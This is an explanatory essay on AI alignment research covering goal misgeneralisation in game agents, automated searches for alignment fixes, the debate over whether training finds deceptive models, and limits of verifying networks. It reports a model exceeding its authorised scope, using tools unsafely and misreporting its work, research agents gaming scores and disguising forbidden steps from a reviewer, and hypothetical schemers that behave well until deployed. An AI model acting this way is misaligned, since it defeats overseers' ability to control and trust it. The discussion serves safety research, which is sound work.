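Ordinary training easily finds a policy that fits the training levels, but it is not the intended policy. Computational hardness does not cause this failure. As with x₂ and x₂ ∧ x₅, both policies fit the training data, so even an algorithm with unlimited time could not tell from the data which one the designers wanted.

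More training levels of the same kind would not help, because "go right" works perfectly on all of them. Testing also depends on the choice of levels. If a policy that ignores the coin gets it in 55.5% of random-coin levels, it has only about a 0.3% chance of getting the coin in all of ten such levels. If the coin is always at the right end, even a million test levels would not show that the policy ignores it.

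When several goals fit the training data equally well, the inductive bias of the training method determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a substitute goal that relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one. They illustrate this with a game in which each key opens one chest and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

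In another game, the training reward was a yellow line in a maze, and the test had a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers meant "line" but not if they meant "yellow", and the training examples don't show which they meant.

To test whether a program has the wrong goal rather than no goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path. One treats the program as an *agent* heading for some goal, and the other as a *device* that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. They tested this method on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. They say the calculations quickly become infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied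 on observed behaviour.

### Levels that separate the goals

The intended policy was also easy to learn once the training data favoured it. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, which was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere in a level.

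Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. If going right gets the coin in 55.5% of those, it misses about 890 coins and earns 0.9% less reward than a policy that always gets the coin. A loss this small could persist if removing it required learning a hidden parity of fifty bits. In CoinRun, however, an agent that turns towards a visible coin slightly more often earns slightly more reward, so gradient descent can improve it in small steps.

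If the informative levels are rare enough, an agent that always goes right loses almost no reward. With ten changed levels in 100,000, it would lose less than 0.005%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy, a shortfall called *regret*. Going right has no regret when the coin is at the right end and the maximum regret when the agent misses a coin it could have reached, however rare such levels are. The method looks promising in the paper's experiments, but it can only find these levels if the level generator can produce them and the reward is correct there.

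A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. A policy that goes to the region and then looks for the cheese would still fit every training maze.

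Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without any rewards from the new levels. Their algorithm explored 50 levels with moved coins, compared them with the training levels, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person could then choose between them at a glance from two pictures, each showing success under one candidate. After this single bit of feedback and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human feedback, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

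### A model that exceeded its instructions

Language-model agents can face a similar ambiguity. On any task that can be finished by permitted means, an agent that uses only those means will earn the same reward as one that uses any means available. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

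Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not say which ones. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain describes safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. The model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to combine this persistence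 with respect for limits.

The cause is not known, and OpenAI plans to investigate it. Training may have included too few tasks in which the agent had to choose between persisting and staying within its permissions, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralisation. Alternatively, the training reward may have depended only on the finished work and so favoured agents that exceeded their instructions, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Unlike the CoinRun training levels, OpenAI's pre-release tests distinguished the intended behaviour from the unintended one.

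### Automated search for remedies

Once a test can detect a failure, developers can search for training methods that improve the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this search to AI agents. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. The agents knew which benchmarks produced the score but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

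The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. If a model started at 0.4 on a benchmark and reached 0.7, the method had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 40%, and making no progress on one of them gives 0. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods achieved these scores:

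| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group affect the content | 60% |
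| Privacy violation | revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The Petri audit is the strongest of the three checks, because Chen and colleagues chose which methods to test on larger models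 and with Petri partly by their scores on the hidden benchmark. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. As in CoinRun, varied tests made it harder for a narrow substitute for the intended behaviour to score well.

The agents' methods also outscored ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

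In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This time the score came from Petri, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

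### Exploiting the score

*Grader exploitation* occurs when unwanted behaviour earns a high score because the test fails to penalise it. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct, and the agent scores badly once the goals come apart. Chen and colleagues found attempts at grader exploitation among their own research agents. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating:

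- 26 resubmitted an unchanged method, since random variation might give it a higher score.
- 10 used training data built to imitate a benchmark.
- 8 disguised a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would approve it.

Some of the 39 did more than one of these. Only one reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

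The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since the monitor counts only what it detects. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the flagged cases, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

Other groups have had similar problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when. The scores also often failed to measure what the researchers cared about. In a project on training strong models under weaker supervision, Anthropic's agents exploited the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment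 research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

### How far the results extend

The shelved model and the automated search suggest that finding a policy that passes a good test is often feasible, and that much of the difficulty is in making the test. The comparison is loose because most of Chen and colleagues' experiments used small models and failures that appear within a short exchange, whereas OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra for long tasks with little supervision. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only in work that takes days. Each attempted remedy would then take much longer to evaluate, so a search could try far fewer of them. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make agents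 more persistent.

For some goals, nobody has a reliable test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if people have to judge the results and sometimes judge wrongly, optimisation will concentrate an agent's errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Chen and colleagues accept this concern, and chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid it. Failures that are new or very rare have no benchmark to optimise. The approach would also fail with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because its score would not reflect how it behaves in use.

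## Is an aligned model harder for training to find than a deceptive one?

A *deceptive model* has a different goal from the intended one and behaves well in training because this serves that goal. For example, it might expect developers to change its weights if it reveals the goal, and so act as they want until it can pursue the goal safely. In training it looks just like an aligned model, so which one developers get depends on the search. In 2021, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy argued about which one a search would find more easily. They were discussing Michael Cohen's safeguard against deceptive models, which he had just announced in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021).

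### Acting only where the likely models agree

The safeguard in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is for a program that watches a human demonstrator and gradually takes over the work. The program has a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the program multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, so models that predict badly lose influence.

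Before each action, the program selects a group of leading models. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The program then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the group gives it. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. With three leading models and two possible actions, this might give:

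| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Program | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the true model of the demonstrator is in the group, the program is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be. A deceptive model in the group can then make the program ask more often, but cannot make it do something the demonstrator would not do. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the group is at most α/w.

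Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agency whose three clients quit if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The program had 531,441 models to consider, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. After 1,000 steps of one run, the model with the most weight gave one recommendation a probability of 0.222. Another model, with about a four-millionth of that weight, gave it 0.111, and the program used the lower figure.

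The proven limit on asking is much weaker. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. For the travel agency, with equal starting weights, this limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Questions must eventually become rare, but the theorem doesn't show that this happens within a useful time.

All of these guarantees assume *realizability*, which here means the true model of the demonstrator is on the list with a weight above zero. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption one of the main weaknesses of their results, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong.

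In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case in which the program has to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose there are N models and N decisions, and on each decision a different model disagrees with all the others. On one of the decisions, the true model is the one that disagrees, and the rest agree on a catastrophic action. The program can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask about all N.

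Kosoy replied with an algorithm for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that the deceptive models have total weight at most ε and that the true model has weight at least δ. The algorithm answers on its own if the models supporting one answer outweigh the rest by more than ε, or if no surviving model supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks a question. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, which is about 1,000 when ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

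Christiano accepted the analysis but suspected that ε/δ could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If each extra bit of length halves a model's weight, a deceptive model that is 100 bits shorter than the intended one has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. A 100-bit difference would not surprise him for models a trillion bits long. The resources the safeguard needs therefore depend on how long the intended model is compared with the deceptive ones.

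### Hubinger's two agents

Hubinger doubted that developers would ever search the way the proposal requires. They use local searches such as gradient descent, which are much more efficient than considering every model but return only one. He wrote that if such a search reaches a deceptive model first, it is "cold comfort" that a correct model exists elsewhere in the class.

He gave a toy model to explain why the deceptive one might come first. Two agents plan in the same way, and each chooses the action a that maximises the expected total

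E[U(s₁) + U(s₂) + … | a],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are future states of the world and U measures how good a state is. The agents differ only in U. If K is the length of the shortest description, then

K(aligned agent) − K(deceptive agent) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive).

Almost any U_deceptive leads to good behaviour in training, because an agent that understands its situation will behave well to protect its goal. U_deceptive can therefore have a very short description. An aligned agent behaves well only if its goal is right, so U_aligned has to encode everything the designers want. Hubinger concluded that the aligned agent would be much more complex and therefore harder for a local search to find.

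### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy argued that any search able to find the deceptive model could also find a safe predictor. A deceptive model that makes a false prediction on purpose must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false. A different algorithm could use the same knowledge to recognise that the answer is uncertain and ask a person. She saw no reason why a search that can find the first algorithm should not find the second, since the two would be about equally complex.

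Hubinger answered that the weights may not contain this knowledge in a form that another algorithm could copy. They might only encode "think up good strategies for achieving X", and the agent would work out how to deceive each time it ran. Kosoy replied that the same planner could then pursue a goal that rewards safe prediction, and that such a goal need not be complicated.

She sketched one. Developers would train a predictor in many artificial environments, drawn at random from a distribution that favours simple ones. Because they built the environments, they would know the true probability qᵢ of every outcome i. Asking for help would earn 0, and predicting probabilities pᵢ would earn, for one choice of the two parameters,

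1 − 0.9 × maxᵢ (pᵢ + 0.01)/(qᵢ + 0.01).

An exact prediction earns 0.1. Giving heads a probability of 0.9 when the coin is fair earns about −0.61, so an unsure predictor does better by asking. Kosoy said this formula was probably not quite right but something like it might work. If a predictor behaved well in n such environments, its chance of failing in another would be about 1/n. A failure rate of one in a million would take about a million trials, a number she considered prohibitive but not exponentially large.

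Hubinger replied that this would catch a model that fails at random, but not one that waits for a sign that training is over. For example, a model with access to text from the internet could learn what year it is and so tell when developers had deployed it. Kosoy answered that her predictor would train only on artificial data. Under realizability, the real environment is also a draw from the distribution used in training, so the model would have no sign to wait for. Hubinger doubted that a system trained this way could compete with others, because successful networks suit the particular kinds of data found in our world.

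Kosoy then suggested that Hubinger's real objection was to realizability, which the original proposal also assumed, and not to the difference between gradient descent and an ideal search. Hubinger at first thought realizability was irrelevant, because a true model with some weight does not help if a deceptive model has more. Kosoy explained that she meant the real environment could be treated as a random draw from the training distribution. Hubinger then agreed that this assumption was the source of the difficulty, but he seriously questioned whether it could hold in practice.

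Kosoy's argument would work if the real world were a typical draw from the distribution of training environments, because good behaviour in a million of those environments would then be strong evidence of good behaviour in the real world. But the real world contains the internet, the developers and other AI systems, and nobody knows how to write down a distribution that would make it a typical draw.

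### Short descriptions and easy searches

Both of them used the length of a description to predict what a search would find. This is unreliable for gradient descent. Suppose S is a hidden set of 50 positions in a string of 100 random bits:

| Rule | Approximate length | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| the number of 1s in S | 100 bits | finds it easily |
| the parity of S | 100 bits | practically never finds it |
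| a list of 1,000 examples and their labels | 101,000 bits | fits it, if the network is large enough |

The first two rules are about equally long because almost all of each description specifies S. But the count is a weighted sum of the inputs, so partial knowledge of S already improves the predictions. Since rules of similar length can differ this much in difficulty, a safe predictor as complex as the deceptive model could still be much harder to find, contrary to Kosoy's argument. But the list is much easier to fit than the parity even though it is a thousand times as long, so Hubinger's aligned agent could be easier to find despite its longer goal.

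Neither of them proved a hardness theorem. A proof would have to specify the goals, the training data and the starting weights, and then show that gradient descent fails to reach the aligned goal, as Shoshani and Shamir did for parities. The toy model shows how a deceptive agent could have a shorter description, but it does not show how much computation training would need to find either agent.

Even the difference in length is uncertain. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that a deceptive model also needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, if only to behave well in training. Both models store these concepts once and differ only in which concepts they use as goals. If a model has a million concepts, it takes about 20 bits to point to any one of them, so a goal built from a few concepts adds very little to a model of a trillion bits. But under a prior that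 halves a model's probability for every extra bit, a 20-bit difference still makes the shorter model about a million times more likely.

Cohen expected deceptive models to be longer because they must compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a part of a program can be longer than the shortest description of the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, adds that a model of a world full of people must already represent goals and planning. A deceptive version may therefore need only a short piece of extra code.

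### Would a limit on computation exclude deception?

A deceptive model has to reason about its situation, which takes computation. Christiano and Hubinger both asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could still be deceptive. If it could not, developers might avoid deception by favouring small circuits.

Demski explains why this probably fails. The simplest way to avoid reasoning is to look up every answer in a table, but a table for 100-bit inputs would have about 10³⁰ entries. A circuit that plans can be far smaller, so the smallest circuit for a difficult task may well contain a planner. Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed counterexamples in which the smallest circuit is a problem, although Demski notes that the conclusion could change under other definitions.

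A penalty that combines length and running time has a similar weakness. In Levin's version, doubling the running time adds as much to the penalty as one extra bit of length. A stricter penalty would rule out slower computations, but a model can spread a long computation over the whole time it is in use. For example, an air traffic control system that has to run for years could slowly work out a password over that time. Even if the smallest circuit were always safe, nobody knows a fast way to find it.

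### Counting goals

Carlsmith gives a broader argument for taking deception seriously. He calls an AI a *schemer* if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. If good performance is a useful way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead an AI to perform well, while the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might reach a schemer's goal by chance, or turn an agent into a schemer because that is the easiest way to improve its score. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks.

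In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to inferring how likely training is to reach a type of goal from how many goals of that type exist. They argued that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs than succeed on them. Modular addition contradicts that prediction, since training could find the one correct table among the vast number that agreed with the training pairs.

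Hubinger replied that this counts functions when it should count settings of the weights, since training selects weights. A simple function may correspond to many more settings than a complicated one, so counting settings need not predict that networks fail to generalise. He maintained that such a count could still favour deception. His reply preserves the form of the argument, but makes it depend on how much of the space of weights leads to each kind of goal, which nobody has measured.

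The path of training also matters, because gradient descent needs each small change to improve the score. An agent that cares about part of what its designers want may earn part of the reward and improve from there. Deception only helps once the agent has a long-term goal, understands that it is in training and connects the two. Carlsmith notes that before an agent understands its situation, training penalises a schemer's goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. He also guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, and suggests increasing that disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. However, training on long tasks may produce long-term goals for reasons unrelated to deception, and the agent may come to understand its situation later.

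Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about systems that only imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a dangerous subroutine inside the imitator.

### Finding the models that disagree

Acting only when all plausible models agree avoids the question of which one training finds first, but it creates another search problem. To check for agreement, a program has to find a plausible model that disagrees or show that none exists.

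*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course, describes a method by Goldwasser and colleagues that looks for two hypotheses that both fit the training data but give different answers on a new input. For ordinary classification with yes-or-no labels, this can take two searches. The program adds the new input to the training set as a positive example and searches for a consistent hypothesis, then repeats the search with that input labeled negative instead. If both searches succeed, it gives no answer.

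The four examples that fitted both x₂ and x₂ ∧ x₅ show how this works. The elimination algorithm finds x₂ if the new input 11000 is labelled positive and x₂ ∧ x₅ if it is labelled negative. Since each label has a consistent rule, the program declines to answer. It does not need information about which rule the designers wanted. If the true rule is in the class, every answer the program gives is correct, because all the consistent hypotheses, including the true rule, agree on it.

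The method is useful only if the program answers most ordinary inputs. Marinov and Fitzgerald show that it does when the training set is large compared with the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The cost and the usefulness both depend on the class:

| Class | Searching for a hypothesis that disagrees | Result |
|---|---|---|
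| Conjunctions | two runs of elimination | fast and useful |
| Three-term DNFs | NP-hard | no known fast method |
| Networks with more hidden nodes than examples | always succeeds | declines every new input |

The last row follows from the ease of fitting large networks. Each answer will always have some network that supports it, so the program has to ignore implausible networks. Cohen and colleagues do this by weighting the models, but if the weights depend on program length, finding the leading models means searching for short programs. They note that restricting their imitator to linear-time programs makes it computable, though still far from practical.

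Developers could train several networks from different starting weights and act only when the networks agree. According to Demski, this works only if the runs are fairly independent. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, 44 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one. But if one choice of training method made all the models safe or all of them unsafe, the chance of getting a safe one would stay at 10%. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to be highly correlated. Kosoy suggested training a second network to give the opposite prediction, then comparing how long the two took to train or how large their weights were.

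None of these methods can find a hypothesis that gradient descent cannot reach. If the label is x₁ except on rare inputs, where it follows a hidden parity, a hundred networks could all learn x₁ and agree on those rare inputs while getting half of them wrong. The networks would not be deceptive, but their agreement would show only that training tends to find x₁. If an aligned model were hard to reach in the same way, it would be missing from the group whose agreement was supposed to make the system safe.

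Demski's most serious objection is that deceptive models can still choose when the system asks for help. For example, they might make a self-driving car stop to ask a question in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. He also thinks realizability, the assumption that one of the models on the list is exactly right, is too strong even for imitation. By a deliberately low estimate, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ models to include an exact copy of his brain.

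### Learning from partly correct models

Kosoy has since worked on learners that do not need a complete model of their environment. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain that realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, fails when the environment contains agents as complex as the learner. If Alice has to model Bob while Bob models Alice, neither can include a full copy of the other. The usual alternative is to try to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in a class without assuming that any is true, but this can be much harder to compute, as it is for a single ReLU node.

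Kosoy and Pathak keep the assumption that one hypothesis is true but let each hypothesis leave part of the environment unspecified. In every round, the learner chooses an action x, an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the outcome and receives a reward. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is y₁ + y₂. The true hypothesis might specify only that y₁ averages x/2. With x = 1, the worst allowed average outcome is about (0.5, −0.87), which gives an average reward of about −0.37, and every other action has a lower worst case. The learner's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of −0.37 per round, so the learner can have low regret without predicting how the adversary will choose y₂.

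Kosoy proved in an earlier paper that a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to about √T, but gave no guarantee about computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when actions and outcomes lie in balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Their simpler method, which maintains an ellipsoid of plausible averages and enlarges it when needed to fit the data, has a regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and other factors, the average regret per round would be about 0.001 for the main algorithm and 0.01 for the simpler one.

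The theorem covers worlds that linear equations can partly describe, but not models of people or searches over neural networks. Kosoy and Pathak call it a small step towards the efficient learners that alignment may require. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so dropping the need for a complete model does not by itself make learning tractable.

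## Checking a model on every input

Testing whether a neural network fits its training set takes one run per example, but proving that it never misbehaves on any input is NP-hard. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks in 2017, as Agarwal (2026) recounts in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Building a network out of a Boolean formula is a simple way to see why.

### From a formula to a network

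Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂).

Each clause gets a hidden ReLU node that outputs max(1 − s, 0), where s is the number of true literals in the clause. (A negated variable ¬x adds 1 − x to s.) The node outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output node computes max(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄, 0), where h₁ to h₄ are the outputs of the hidden nodes, so it gives 1 exactly when the whole formula is true:

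| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an output of 1 means a forbidden action. Only the input 001 causes it, and if we add the clause (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) and a node for it, no input does. Deciding whether any input causes the forbidden action is therefore the same as deciding whether any input makes the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem.

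Networks usually accept real numbers as well as bits, and this one can give the wrong output on them. If all three inputs are ½, every clause has s of at least 1, so the network outputs 1 even with the fifth clause in place. We can prevent this by subtracting, for each variable, the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ from the output node's sum. This amount is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and two ReLU nodes can compute it as max(xᵢ, 0) − max(2xᵢ − 1, 0). The finished network has one hidden node per clause and two per variable, so the translation is fast, and a fast method for checking such networks would solve satisfiability quickly too.

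One run of the network is enough to confirm a bad input, but there may be no short proof that none exists. Checking a network on every input is itself a search, and it is hard because it requires ruling out every possible bad input.

### What verifiers can handle

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs in some region. One fast kind of verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, take x − max(2x − 1, 0) for x between 0 and 1. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier computes that the difference lies between −1 and 1. The true range is only 0 to ½, and the verifier misses this because it ignores that both terms depend on the same x. Its bounds always contain the true range, but they may be too loose to show whether the property holds.

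Exact verifiers split the problem into cases according to which ReLU nodes are active, because the network is linear within each case. Here there are two cases: the network outputs x when x is below ½ and 1 − x when x is above ½, and the output ranges from 0 to ½ in both. The method becomes difficult when there are many cases, and fifty nodes that could each be active or inactive give up to about 10¹⁵.

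According to Agarwal, exact tools such as Reluplex and Marabou are practical for moderate-sized components, including embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers with a restricted range of inputs. It is an open question how much of a current language model's behaviour such methods could cover. These tools also can only check properties written as linear inequalities, such as "the output is at least 0.5", and nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" that way.

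### What testing can establish

Developers can instead test a model on random inputs. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that it passes 30,000 independent tests is (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%. A model that passes all of them therefore has a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. In general, if a model passes n such tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence, regardless of the model's size.

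This may not be enough for a model in heavy use. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. Bounding the rate at one in a billion takes about three billion tests, and someone or something has to check each result for failure.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested. A formula network with 100 variables and a single bad input would almost certainly pass 30,000 random tests, but a person who knew that input could use it to cause the forbidden action every time. In theory, a model could misbehave only on inputs that no tester can produce.

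### The Alignment Trap

Several papers use facts like these to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, makes the boldest claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao reports that a computer check of the core proofs is in progress.

One of its theorems is that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a formula has no satisfying input. The proof constructs a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make a given formula true, so the policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. The proof also assumes that the system can compute any such formula. This worst-case result is much the same as the hardness result for ReLU networks.

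Yao then extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally. With m input bits, one unsafe input gives a failure rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof also covers any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ, a limit that shrinks as m grows. The proof does not support Yao's conclusion that a standard such as one failure in a billion cannot be verified for sufficiently complex systems. With 30 or more input bits, 2⁻ᵐ is less than one in a billion, so the proof does not cover that standard. Three billion random tests without a failure would support the standard at 95% confidence, at least for inputs like those tested.

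Another theorem states that safe policies have *measure zero*, meaning that randomly chosen weights would be safe with probability 0. The proof relies on the claim that unsafe weights lie arbitrarily close to all safe ones. This claim is wrong for a policy that is safe by some margin. Yao notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough change uses up only part of it. Yao's experiment also fits poorly with the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

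According to a further theorem, training almost never reaches a safe policy. The theorem assumes that the set of safe policies is extremely thin and that training follows a generic path through the space of weights. But gradient descent does not follow a generic path. For example, the function x² + y² has its minimum at a single point of the plane. A random curve would almost surely miss that point, but gradient descent with a step size of ½ reaches it in one step from any starting point.

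The informal argument behind the theorems is that a rule can be learned from examples only if somebody already knows how it applies in every case. The networks that learned modular addition from 30% of the table are a counterexample. Safety rules may be much harder to learn from examples than addition, but that would be due to the rules themselves, not to a logical contradiction in machine learning.

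### No Certificate for Alignment

A verification procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it runs in polynomial time. A 2026 preprint by Agarwal, an independent researcher, makes the more limited claim that no procedure can have all three properties when alignment means behaving correctly on an open-ended range of inputs, although any two are possible together.

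Half of the argument is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, this claim rests on the theorem by Katz and colleagues and on the assumption that P differs from NP. Agarwal states the claim for any non-trivial property of what a network computes, which is too broad because some of these properties are easy to check. For example, a single run decides whether a network outputs at least ½ on the all-zeros input. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

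A sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, even if P equals NP. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tests only a finite list of inputs may be unable to distinguish them.

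But a verifier that can read the weights only has to compare θ with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof covers only what the verifier could learn by testing inputs. The theorem is therefore a limit on testing from outside. If P equaled NP, a verifier could use the weights to check linear properties of ReLU networks exactly in polynomial time.

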